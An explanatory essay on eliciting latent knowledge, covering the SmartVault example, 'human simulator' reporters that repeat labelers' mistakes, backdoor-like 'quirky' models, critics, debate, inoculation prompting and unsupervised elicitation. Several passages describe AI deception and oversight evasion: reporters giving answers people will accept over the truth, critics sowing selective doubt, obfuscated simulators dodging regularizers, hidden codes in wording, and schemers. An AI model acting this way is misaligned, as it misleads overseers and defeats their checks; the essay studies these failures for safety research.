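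That experiment measured mistakes that students picked up by accident. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) instead built 12 datasets to teach language models specific mistakes on purpose. They trained the models to give correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and systematically wrong ones when the name "Bob" appeared. A quirky model is thus a truthful reporter with one exception, triggered by a name instead of a lamp. Mallen and colleagues then trained probes and tested whether the probes' outputs matched the truth in Bob's contexts, where the model's answers did not.

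A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best method fed the probe the model's activity for both possible answers to the same question. It recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the model's own answers scored 1.0 with Alice and 0.2 with Bob, the probe would score about 0.91 with Bob. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the method recovered 75% of the difference.

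The probes worked best on the model's middle layers, which process the text before the last layers produce an answer. Probes on these layers usually recovered the model's internal estimate of the true answer, regardless of the answer it then gave, so a model can apparently work out the true answer and then replace it with Bob's. In a separate test, a method that detects unusual internal activity distinguished untruthful from truthful behavior with an AUROC of 0.95.

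Training favors keeping the truth in quirky models because they need it whenever Alice appears. If the lamp always fools the labelers, their labels never require a model to identify a glass copy correctly. In ARC's proposal, the truth survives because the predictor has to represent the object as glass to forecast how it will sparkle, whatever answers the reporter is trained to give. Wrong labels can't erase anything from the predictor if the trainers freeze it and train only the reporter, but they lose that guarantee if they train both together.

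Knowing that a model represents the truth internally doesn't tell us how to train a probe to read it, because a probe is a simple reporter and faces the same ambiguity. In the lamp example, the truth and the labeler's opinion match on 9,900 of the 10,000 clips, so a probe trained on those clips could be tracking either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes such a failure in practice. A truth probe can give wrong results even when the truth is still linearly recoverable from the same activity. Testing the probe on data like its training data doesn't reveal the fault, so researchers need test cases in which the things it might be tracking differ.

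A probe's training data may matter as much as where in the network the probe is attached. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared probes in Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU questions. This is mildly encouraging for ARC's plan to train on cases that people find easy, since people are also least likely to label simple statements wrongly. However, people knew the answers to the exam questions, whereas they don't know the truth about the transistor theft.

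### Does the better-fitting answer win?

The human simulator's lower loss matters only if gradient descent tends to find the reporter that fits best. Research on shortcut learning gives reason to doubt that it does. A shortcut is a feature that helps a network in training but causes errors later, as when a network recognizes an animal by its background. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut as a feature that a network relies on too heavily when another feature points to a different answer.

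Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data in which each example had two hidden features, a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less reliable or, in some runs, equally reliable. They mixed both into an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution.

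The researchers trained the networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 combinations of the two features, including many where the features disagreed. They compared each network with a classifier that weighed the features optimally. When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. For example, they did this when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its contribution was 64 times as large as the other feature's.

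Deeper networks favored the shortcut more strongly. Linear models showed almost no preference for it, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced one. The researchers also derived the result mathematically for wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. They found the same effect in images of a circle and a square whose colors were the two features. A standard image network favored the larger shape's color even when it was the less reliable guide.

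In these experiments, networks relied on a feature that was easier to extract even when it was a few percentage points less predictive. If 1% of a dataset's labels contain predictable mistakes, the human simulator gains at most one percentage point in accuracy over the truthful reporter. Differences in how easy the relevant features are to extract could plausibly matter more than that.

A network's preference for features that are easy to read could favor either reporter. The labeler's opinion predicts the labels slightly better than the truth does. If the truth is easy to read from the predictor's state, a network may learn to report it and never pick up the mistakes, even though its loss stays higher. If the labeler's opinion is easier to read, the network may learn that instead, even if every label is correct. The prompts that contained the supervisor's verdict were an extreme case of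 this. Hermann and colleagues used small datasets, so their results don't show whether the preference would last through training on millions of labels, where even small differences in loss add up.

A network may learn a predictable mistake even when the mistake is rare. In 2025, researchers found that a few hundred consistent examples could be enough to teach a large language model a specific behavior, even when they made up a tiny fraction of its training data. A few hundred clips of glass under the same lamp might therefore teach a reporter the exception, regardless of the total number of clips.

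### Copied mistakes and the full human simulator

These experiments show networks copying mistakes, but they don't show that any network has learned a general model of its labelers and uses it in place of the truth. A student that repeats its supervisor's errors on new questions may have learned a set of exceptions to the truth, or it may be simulating the supervisor on every question. Both kinds of student behave alike when the new questions resemble the old ones, and Burns and colleagues measured agreement mostly on such questions. The quirky models don't distinguish these possibilities either, because a network can follow a rule about the name "Bob" without modeling anyone's mind.

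The dangerous reporter is one that trains on situations people understand, then gives their mistaken answer when something new fools them. Burns and colleagues tested a related kind of generalization by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, then testing them on hard ones. The training puzzles were rated at most 800 to 1300, depending on the run, and the hard puzzles were rated 2000 or more. Training improved the models' average performance over all puzzles, but on the hard ones they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse.

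This result might come from a model that had learned to find the moves an average player would find, or from one that had learned nothing useful about hard puzzles. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish the two, which would require comparing the model's moves with those that average players actually choose. On the language datasets, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the rest, so the failure isn't universal.

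Most of this evidence also doesn't involve human mistakes. The part-of-speech taggers that Chong and colleagues trained did copy an estimated 48% to 68% of the crowd's mistakes. But nobody checked whether the taggers represented the experts' answer internally while giving the crowd's. If they didn't, the crowd's answer was the only one they had learned, and a better reporter would have had no hidden knowledge to reveal.

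Burns and colleagues propose a test that would come closer, in which third-grade children supervise the strongest available models. The children would make real human mistakes, adults could supply the correct answers, and a model that has read a lot about children might be able to predict what they would say.

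## Can the advantage be removed?

Christiano and colleagues treat label errors as secondary. They think trainers can probably reduce the errors, that the truthful reporter looks hard to find even without them, and that a method that found it would probably tolerate a few errors. They also think it is easier to start by working out how training could learn the right thing from perfect labels, and consider mistakes later. Trainers will probably have to change the training procedure anyway, and until they know the new procedure, they can't say what data it needs or what would make those data perfect.

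Yudkowsky gives data quality more weight, and his remedies restrict what the system can learn instead of correcting its labels. One is to let the system learn the concept "strawberry" well and then stop the concept from growing more complex, so that it has no room for a model of User2. Another is to make the system keep everything it infers about User2 in one part of its model. He doesn't think the problem looks impossible for machine learning, but he warns that a more capable system may get around such rules. In *AGI Ruin*, he calls none of the difficulties he lists impossible in principle, but thinks people are not on course to solve them in practice on the first critical try.

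Christiano and colleagues say the disagreement is about which part of the problem will be most productive to work on first. In their appendix, they propose four ways to deal with the errors.

### Penalizing only clear mistakes

A reporter that has to reproduce human answers loses points for every arbitrary feature of those answers that it fails to match. Christiano and colleagues would use a more lenient loss instead. To score an answer A, the trainers generate an alternative answer A′ and show both to a person. A gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise.

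Suppose the trainers have 10,000 SmartVault clips and the reporter answers in a few words. The table shows the number of clips on which the truthful reporter incurs a penalty.

| What happens in the clips | Clips | Penalties if the answer must match the label | Penalties under the forgiving loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass under the lamp, and the labeler is sure it is a diamond | 100 | 100 | 100 |
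| Fog hides an empty pedestal, and the labeler guesses "diamond present" | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The labeler writes "still there" and the reporter says "on the pedestal" | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| The labeler and the truthful reporter give the same answer | 6,840 | 0 | 0 |

A human simulator that predicts wording, guesses and illusions incurs no penalty under either loss. Its advantage over a model that reports the truth falls from 0.316 to 0.01, and all of the remaining advantage comes from mistakes people make confidently.

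The forgiving loss also changes how much the simulator can gain by hedging. For a yes/no question, let c be the chance that the labeler confidently rejects the true answer, and r the chance that the labeler confidently rejects the false one. Someone who is unsure rejects neither. The truthful reporter pays c on average, and a reporter that gives the false answer pays r, so:

advantage = average of max(0, c − r)

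Under log loss, the simulator gained by giving a probability of one half on questions that fooled half of the labelers. Here c and r are equal on those questions, so the simulator gains nothing.

Christiano and colleagues raise the objection that one prediction is rarely unambiguously worse than another. If the diamond does stay in the room, an answer that gave this a 10% chance isn't obviously worse than one that gave it 90%. Their solution is to have the reporter answer questions about one definite course of events, so that each answer is either right or wrong. The trainers draw this course of events at random from those to which the predictor assigns some probability. To get a probability from the reporter, they draw many of these and count the answers.

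### An AI critic that raises doubts

The 100 lamp clips still count under the forgiving loss because the labelers are sure of what they see. Christiano and colleagues would therefore train an AI critic to point out how the labeler might be wrong, for example because this lamp makes glass sparkle like diamond. A labeler who can't rule that out makes no judgment, and the clip then adds nothing to either reporter's loss.

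People can abstain often without much harm, as long as they remain confident about a reasonable number of clips and are almost never wrong about those. Christiano and colleagues have in mind an error rate as low as one in a billion, and don't consider that extraordinary for a person when a critic is pointing out possible mistakes. They also expect the critic's task to be fairly easy. An AI system that can predict the footage, the truth and the human's judgment must have a clear model of how people draw conclusions, so it should be able to detect when a conclusion is wrong.

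Some evidence suggests that critics can catch mistakes that people make confidently. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize ChatGPT's answers, mostly computer code. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone. In the SmartVault, a false report would usually mean discarding a usable label, which is better than keeping a wrong one.

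Other evidence on AI assistance is less favorable. The participants in Recchia's experiment became no more accurate when GPT-4 suggested how to research a question, although a suggestion is weaker help than a specific criticism. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether raters tend to ignore an AI assistant or follow it slavishly. It also cites OpenAI experiments in which people debated each other before a judge, and dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

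In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated AI may be able to make a person uncertain about anything. If it did this for all 10,000 clips, the trainers would notice because they would have no labels left. Doubt about only some of the clips would be harder to spot. Suppose 200 clips show glass copies in ordinary light, which people correctly recognize as glass. A critic that makes the labelers too unsure to label those 200 clips removes every clip that penalizes a reporter for calling glass a diamond. A reporter that always calls glass a diamond would then fit the remaining data perfectly.

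To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would rely on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, or iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems they already trust to help train slightly more capable ones. Both are meant to make the critic trustworthy. But the critic may have information about the lamp and still have learned to produce whatever persuades people, so training it raises the same difficulty as training the reporter. The critic's task is easier in one respect, because a person who is told about the lamp can test it.

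### Training on fewer labels

Christiano and colleagues also suggest making the reporter learn from less data. If 1% of labels contain fully predictable mistakes, the human simulator saves 8,080 bits on 100,000 labels, 808 bits on 10,000 and 81 bits on 1,000. A training method that favors the truthful reporter by 1,000 bits would therefore still select it with either of the smaller datasets, but not with the largest.

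Labelers can also take more care with a small dataset. At an hour per clip, one labeler would need about five working years to label 10,000 clips and about 500,000 working years to label a billion.

However, the methods that speed up learning must not favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues therefore rule out speeding up the reporter's learning by letting it share parameters with the predictor, since the simulator could then reuse the predictor's model of people. They also doubt that the remedy would be enough on its own, because the hardest cases may require a lot of data.

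### Finding the labels that tip the result

If the dataset has to be large, the trainers could save their most careful checks for the labels that determine which reporter training favors. Christiano and colleagues reason that if there are only a few such labels, an algorithm could probably identify them as outliers with an unusual influence on the result. The trainers could then discard those labels or recheck the clips.

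They suggest using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example were missing from its training data. At the end of training, the parameters are at a point where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Without one of the examples, they no longer cancel, and the parameters would settle somewhere else. For a dataset of n examples:

change in f after removing an example ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹g

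Here f is a model answer that the trainers care about, ∇f describes how f responds to small changes in the parameters, and g is the removed example's gradient. H is the curvature of the average loss, and multiplying by its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. The formula lets the trainers estimate every example's effect without retraining the model each time.

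For the SmartVault, f would be the reporter's answer in a scene where the truthful reporter and the human simulator are known to disagree. Christiano and colleagues assume that the trainers have such scenes and have kept them out of the training data. A trusted person could create such a scene by putting a glass copy under the lamp.

A small example shows when this works. Suppose ten clips show glass under the lamp, and the reporter gives all of them the same number, from 0 ("no diamond") to 1 ("diamond present"). Training minimizes half the squared difference between that number and the labels, so the reporter learns to give the labels' average.

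| Labelers fooled | Reporter's answer | Estimated change after removing one wrong label | Estimated change after removing one correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | −0.02 | +0.08 |

When only one labeler is fooled, the wrong label is by far the most influential. But when eight of ten are fooled, the wrong labels agree with each other, so the two correct ones look like the outliers. Discarding the most surprising labels would then remove the correct ones and make the reporter worse.

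The trainers know this scene contains glass, so they can look for labels that push the answer toward "diamond present," even weakly, and they would find all eight. But the formula would understate the labels' combined effect. Its eight estimates add up to −0.16, while removing all eight labels would lower the answer by 0.8, to zero.

Newer methods look for wrong labels without needing known examples of them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes one that needs only the trained model and its labeled training examples. It checks 5,000 examples in 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics processor, about a hundredth of the time the model took to train. Even after a model had fitted 99–100% of its wrong labels, the method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96.

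That would greatly reduce the work of checking, but it would not meet the standard ARC discusses. Suppose the method scored 0.95 on the 10,000 clips with 100 mistakes, and the scores of right and wrong labels formed two bell curves of the same width. To catch 90 of the mistakes, the trainers would also have to re-examine about 1,500 correct labels. Ten mistakes would remain, and Christiano and colleagues want fewer than one. Predictable mistakes might also be harder to find than average, as Chong and colleagues found with language models they trained on crowd labels.

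Checking a clip again corrects a careless mistake. It doesn't help if nobody knows what the lamp does to glass, so the trainers have to discard the clip. But filtering can also discard correct labels. In ARC's strategy of having a trusted operator fool the observers, the operator's labels are surprising because they are true and contradict what an ordinary observer would believe. A filter that removes surprising labels could remove them first.

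### A debate that tolerates wrong answers

In a 2025 proposal from UK AISI, Hilton and Irving accept that some human answers will be wrong and try to stop the wrong answers from deciding the outcome. They start from debate, in which one AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true and another, Bob, argues that it is false. The two systems break the dispute into smaller and smaller questions until they reach ones that a person can answer, and those answers decide who wins.

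Asking a question several times can correct random errors but not systematic ones, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Hilton and Irving try to force this with a rule called Bob rejection. Bob chooses a classifier that accepts or rejects each question, and it may reject at most a fraction ε of them. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any other.

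Suppose Alice claims that the diamond is still in the vault, and her case depends on a person judging that the object on the pedestal sparkles like a diamond. Bob rejects questions about how objects look under this lamp and changes the answer to no. Alice then needs another argument, perhaps from the object's weight. With debaters of unlimited ability, she can win if and only if some argument for her claim would still hold despite errors in any fraction ε of the questions.

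The guarantee assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but their error rate depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally face, all involving objects under misleading lamps. Trained debaters might steer every debate toward those questions, and then people would be wrong every time. Hilton and Irving point out that the trainers can always observe which questions come up in debates, but may not know which questions people normally face. The bound on the error rate is an assumption for both sets of questions.

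A classifier that covers every possible question is also too large for Bob to write down. Hilton and Irving would instead save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, and the protocol resets him after each one so that his answers stay consistent. It tests him on randomly chosen questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff must have worked out his whole strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Hilton and Irving are not sure how to let him develop it during the debate.

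A commenter asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. One suggestion in the replies was to give some questions larger teams, more expertise and more time, and see how often the answers change. This gives some idea of ε if the trainers know which range of questions to sample, but it can't detect a mistake that the larger team would also make, such as one about unknown transistor physics. The other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The person who suggested this said it wasn't "amazing." It measures how much error the protocol can guard against while still doing useful work, which may be less than the amount people actually make.

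The same commenter worried that Bob might have too much power. The questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If Bob knows the dispute when he chooses his classifier, as he does in the version with Cliff, he might reject every question relevant to this vault and still stay below ε. Alice could then lose even when the diamond is safe, so Hilton and Irving's rule, which protects against false claims, may also block true ones.

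### Telling the model what is wrong with its labels

The remedies so far are meant to improve the labels or limit their effect on a verdict. Inoculation prompting leaves the wrong labels in place and changes the instructions that come with them. As *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes it, trainers add prompts to the training data that ask for the unwanted behavior, then leave those prompts out when they use the model. Two papers from October 2025 are named after the method. In the one from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), adding a single system prompt to the training data reduced unwanted side effects of training.

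The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes an experiment similar to the lamp example. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance had higher scores. A model that learns this pattern is less accurate when the pattern no longer holds. In some runs, the training prompt told the model to rely on the pattern. When tested without that instruction, the model was much more accurate than one trained on the same data without it. The best of six prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern, and prompts that specified which reviews to rate higher worked better than vague ones.

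*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains the effect by comparing the labels with what the model would already say under each prompt. Put in bits, the comparison is:

change required for an answer = log2(share of labels giving that answer ÷ probability the model already gives it)

Suppose that 99% of the labels for lamp clips are "diamond present," while the model recognizes the glass and gives that answer a probability of 1%. To match the labels, training has to raise the answer's log-probability by 6.6 bits. If adding "The labelers mistake glass under this lamp for diamond. Answer as they would." to the prompt raises the probability to 90%, training has only 0.14 bits left to add. The prompt already accounts for most of the mistake, so training puts little pressure on the model to change how it answers without that prompt.

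An inoculated model resembles a truthful reporter, but it may still repeat the mistake when something in the prompt triggers it, just as the quirky models gave wrong answers when "Bob" appeared. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow such triggers while keeping the traits that trainers want. It uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get other prompts, including neutral ones and some that say the opposite of the inoculation prompt.

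For label errors, the main limitation is that trainers must know about a fault to describe it. If they know about the lamp, they could instead remove the lamp clips, although a prompt would save them from finding every one. A general instruction to answer as the labeler would might cover unknown faults, but a model that predicts people well would then assign high probability to all the labels, including the 9,900 correct ones. By the same formula, it would learn almost nothing from training.

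### Doing without human labels

A more drastic remedy is to stop using human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, train a language model on labels that it generates itself. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together, according to this score:

score = α × (sum of the log probability of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

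The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. The constant α sets the weight of this term. The second term penalizes logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. Without it, the algorithm could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

ICM typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

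Training Llama 3 models on these labels worked as well as training them on correct labels in two tests, one of math solutions and one of common misconceptions. It worked better than training on crowd workers' labels for judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also tested a task on which the model was better than people, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, and the method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. They then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

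A reporter trained this way can't gain by predicting a labeler's mistakes, because there is no labeler. It could still learn the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model couldn't have known about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. A more worrying possibility is that the reporter learns human opinion instead of the truth, because a language model knows human opinion well and that opinion is largely coherent. The test of common misconceptions is somewhat reassuring, since the labels followed the truth on questions where many people believe something false. However, informed people know those answers, so labels that followed expert opinion would have scored just as well.

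*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of failure directly. Fabien Roger, a co-author, had also worked on ICM. The paper tests several kinds of probe and a prompting method that uses less compute than ICM's fine-tuning and produces labels of similar accuracy, but it doesn't test the fine-tuning itself. One probe was trained on easy questions with correct labels, much like the reporter in ARC's first proposal.

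One study added distracting features, unrelated to correctness, to pairs of math solutions. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, the answers of nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The methods seemed to pick up whatever feature was most prominent to the model, even when the prompt specified another.

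Two other tests resemble the SmartVault. In one, at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, and the methods had to recognize malicious ones. Only the probe trained on easy questions exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a smaller one. The other test mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the value judgments as on the math. Combining several methods helped only in some cases.

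Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. People use these methods when they have no correct labels, so they can't check whether the method has found the truth. An owner who asks about the transistor theft would be in that position.

### Why the tie returns

Suppose one of these remedies works perfectly and the trainers catch all 100 lamp clips. If they discard the clips, the truthful reporter and the human simulator both match the other 9,900 labels and have zero loss. If they correct the labels to "no diamond," a simulator that predicts an unaided person does worse than the truthful reporter, because it still answers "diamond present" on all 100.

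But the corrected labels came from people who had a critic's advice, more time or a debate to listen to, and a simulator can learn to predict those people instead of unaided ones. Yudkowsky makes the same point about User3, a third person who overrides User2's mistakes. The system can model User3 too. A simulator of the better-informed labeler matches all 10,000 labels, but after the transistor theft it still reports that the diamond is safe, unless the extra help has also taught people the physics behind the attack.

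Inductive bias then decides between the reporters, as it does whenever the labels are perfect. Christiano and colleagues think we would be "in a really good place" if it favored the truthful reporter. Only a very small part of the data would support the simulator, and they find it easy to imagine that ordinary progress in machine learning would let trainers discount that part. If the bias favors the simulator, training will produce the simulator even from perfect labels, so the trainers would have to change something other than the labels.

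## Is this adversarial selection?

Predictable mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a lower loss than the truthful reporter, and even with perfect labels the inductive bias may favor the simulator. To the trainers, this can look like playing against an opponent. Adversarial selection is an exact version of that idea, in which training returns the model that does the most harm among all those with low enough loss.

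To write this down, let L(f) be the loss of a reporter f on the training labels, and let L* be the lowest loss of any reporter the network can represent. The tolerance δ is the amount by which training may fall short of L*. H(f) measures harm, for example the chance that the SmartVault's owner loses the diamond by relying on f. Then:

low-loss set = every reporter f with L(f) ≤ L* + δ

adversarial selection returns the f in the low-loss set with the highest H(f)

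Perfect labels would not protect against such a process. The low-loss set would include the truthful reporter, but also reporters that answer every training question correctly and give false answers elsewhere. The most harmful of these would tell the truth wherever its owner could check and give false answers everywhere else, because the owner would soon notice a reporter that was wrong in every new scene.

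The human simulator is close to this, but not the same. Suppose the reporter faces 1,000 new scenes after training. People can see what happened in 800. They misjudge another 100, including 5 with glass under the lamp, and can't tell what happened in the remaining 100. The human simulator gives false answers about the scenes people misjudge, but only uncertain answers about the unclear ones.

| Reporter | Labels matched in the 10,000 training clips | False answers in 1,000 new scenes |
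|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 9,900 | 0 |
| Truthful reporter with a narrow exception | 10,000 | 5 |
| Human simulator | 10,000 | 100 |
| Most harmful reporter | 10,000 | 200 |

### What label errors change

In the lamp example, L* is zero and the truthful reporter has a loss of 0.01, so it is in the low-loss set if δ is 0.02 but not if δ is 0.005.

A benign chooser returns the least harmful reporter in the set. With a tolerance of 0.02, that is the truthful reporter. With a tolerance of 0.005, every reporter in the set matches at least 9,950 labels, so even a benign chooser has to return one that copies at least 50 of the lamp mistakes. In general, no chooser can return the truthful reporter when the loss advantage exceeds δ.

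Label errors therefore worsen the best possible result. They matter much less to an adversary, because it could already return a very harmful reporter when every label was correct.

Nobody knows the value of δ for a real training run. Networks sometimes rely on a feature that is easy to extract even when another predicts the labels slightly better, so δ could be larger than a loss advantage of 0.01.

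Within the low-loss set, the human simulator still fits the labels no better than the truthful reporter with exceptions, but it does far more harm.

### Three tests

We can compare training on mistaken labels with adversarial selection by asking whether the training produces the worst model, whether it adapts to countermeasures, and whether we can predict from the data how it will fail.

Unlike an adversary, gradient descent doesn't take harm into account. Suppose the owner installs a system that floods the building whenever the reporter says the diamond is gone. False alarms would then be the most harmful mistake, so an adversary would switch to a reporter that raises them. Gradient descent would take the same steps as before, because the labels don't reflect the damage a flood would do.

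Whether training works around a countermeasure depends on the countermeasure. If the trainers discard the lamp clips, the pressure to call that glass a diamond disappears, and the training process doesn't search for another mistake to replace it. But if they add a penalty to the loss, gradient descent will reduce the penalty in any way it can, including ways they didn't intend.

A test the trainers apply only after training has a weaker effect. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a truthful reporter, 70% produce a simulator that the test recognizes, and 10% produce a simulator that it misses. If the trainers discard every recognized simulator and train again, they end up with a truthful reporter two-thirds of the time and an undetected simulator one-third of the time, up from 10%. An adversary that knew about the test would supply an undetected simulator every time.

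Failures caused by label errors are also partly predictable. Someone who knows that the labelers mistake glass for diamond under the lamp can predict that the reporter will make the same mistake, and can test it there. An adversary's reporter could fail in any scene outside the training data. However, no one can tell from the lamp clips how far the mistake will spread, or foresee the transistor attack from them.

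### The case for assuming the worst

Training on mistaken labels is therefore not adversarial selection in the strict sense. Some researchers still think it wise to plan as if it were. Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally." SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual form of gradient descent and estimates each step from a random sample of the data.

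They mainly worry that researchers might not have time to replace a strategy that stops working. A strategy that works for human-level AI systems might depend on those systems being unable to outsmart people. It could then fail soon after they become able to, possibly without a clear warning. A strategy that works in the worst case would not depend on how quickly AI improves or what the models learn.

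Christiano and colleagues also think the worst case may be easier to study, because researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and run one. They differ on the odds that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, which Christiano put at about 50%. They argue that even a failed search could show where the best strategies fail, and so what to measure in real systems.

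Earlier in 2021, Christiano had compared his approach to theoretical computer science, where the worst case for an algorithm might be a particular graph on which it runs slowly. A theorist can study that graph without believing that anyone will ever run the algorithm on it. Similarly, Christiano didn't claim that his stories of failure would come true. He considered one of them, about an AI that feeds its cameras a convincing fiction, "pretty likely eventually" but far from certain.

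The breaker in ARC's method can propose only plausible stories. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicted the world by simulating every atom in it. He rejected this version because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, although he thought the problem remained in a more complicated form.

ARC's worst case also differs from adversarial selection in what is being chosen. An adversary chooses the reporter. The breaker chooses a possible world, which includes how the predictor represents things and which reporters are simple, and the training method then determines the reporter. If f_w is the reporter that training returns in world w, then:

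ARC's worst case = the highest H(f_w) over all plausible worlds w

In any one of these worlds, an adversary would do at least as much harm as f_w, since f_w is one of the low-loss reporters it could choose. A strategy can therefore pass ARC's test and still fail against a true adversary if some low-loss reporters are terrible but no plausible world leads training to them.

### The obfuscated human simulator

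The strongest support for treating training as an adversary comes from attempts to penalize the human simulator. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions. Some contestants proposed a regularizer, an extra term in the loss, that relies on the fact that a human simulator must contain a model of people.

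One version of the test would train a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's internal activity and penalize the reporter if the second model succeeded. Another would measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people well. A truthful reporter gives the same answers as people in easy scenes, so the test has to use other behavior, such as how people answer when they are unsure or how uncertain they say they are.

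ARC's counterexample is a "deliberately obfuscated human simulator," which gives the same answers as an ordinary simulator but is too scrambled to adapt easily to another task. An extreme version could use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of rewriting a program so that others can run it but learn almost nothing useful from its code. ARC thinks much simpler scrambling would defeat the actual proposals. Unscrambling the reporter could be harder than training a new model of people from scratch, so access to it wouldn't help the second model.

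Some made-up numbers show why the regularizer might fail. Suppose training favors the reporter with the lowest total of description length and penalty:

| Reporter | Description | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 50,000 bits | 0 | 50,000 bits |
| Human simulator | 10,000 bits | 60,000 bits | 70,000 bits |
| Obfuscated human simulator | 15,000 bits | 0 | 15,000 bits |

The penalty makes the ordinary simulator worse than the truthful reporter, but scrambling the simulator adds only 5,000 bits and avoids the penalty. If scrambling took more than 40,000 bits, the truthful reporter would have the lowest total. The counterexample therefore works only if simulation is much simpler than translation, as ARC assumes. Gradient descent must also find the scrambled version. It could, because every small change that makes the simulator harder to adapt also reduces the penalty,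 but no one has shown this happening.

Other proposals met similar counterexamples. One would reward a reporter whose answers help another AI, for instance to work out the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by hiding a code in its choice of words. If the trainers removed the variation in wording, it could hide the code in invented details about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC kept track of how much each counterexample assumed. It considered this second code "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and gave prizes to proposals that only such a code could defeat.

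Training many reporters and keeping those that agree wouldn't help either. Agreement is useful only if some reporters are truthful, and finding even one would already solve most of the problem. If training favors a particular simulator, that simulator will appear most often, and this method will select it. One contestant suggested looking for the truthful reporter among the outliers instead. The reply was that there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator to behave differently outside the training data, and that each may be more likely than the truthful reporter. The outliers would then mostly be simulators too.

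In all these examples, the regularizer creates an incentive to evade it, because the trainers made its penalty part of what training minimizes. Training adapts to the penalty even without any preference for harm.

### Does gradient descent find the bad models?

The reply about outliers depends on how likely each modified simulator is. According to some arguments in AI safety, training will probably produce a bad model simply because there are many more bad models than good ones. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes an argument of this kind about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any goal, while a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one, so schemers outnumber well-behaved systems among the models that earn high reward.

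Belrose and Pope respond that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways get nearly every other problem wrong. Yet networks trained on such data learn to solve new problems.

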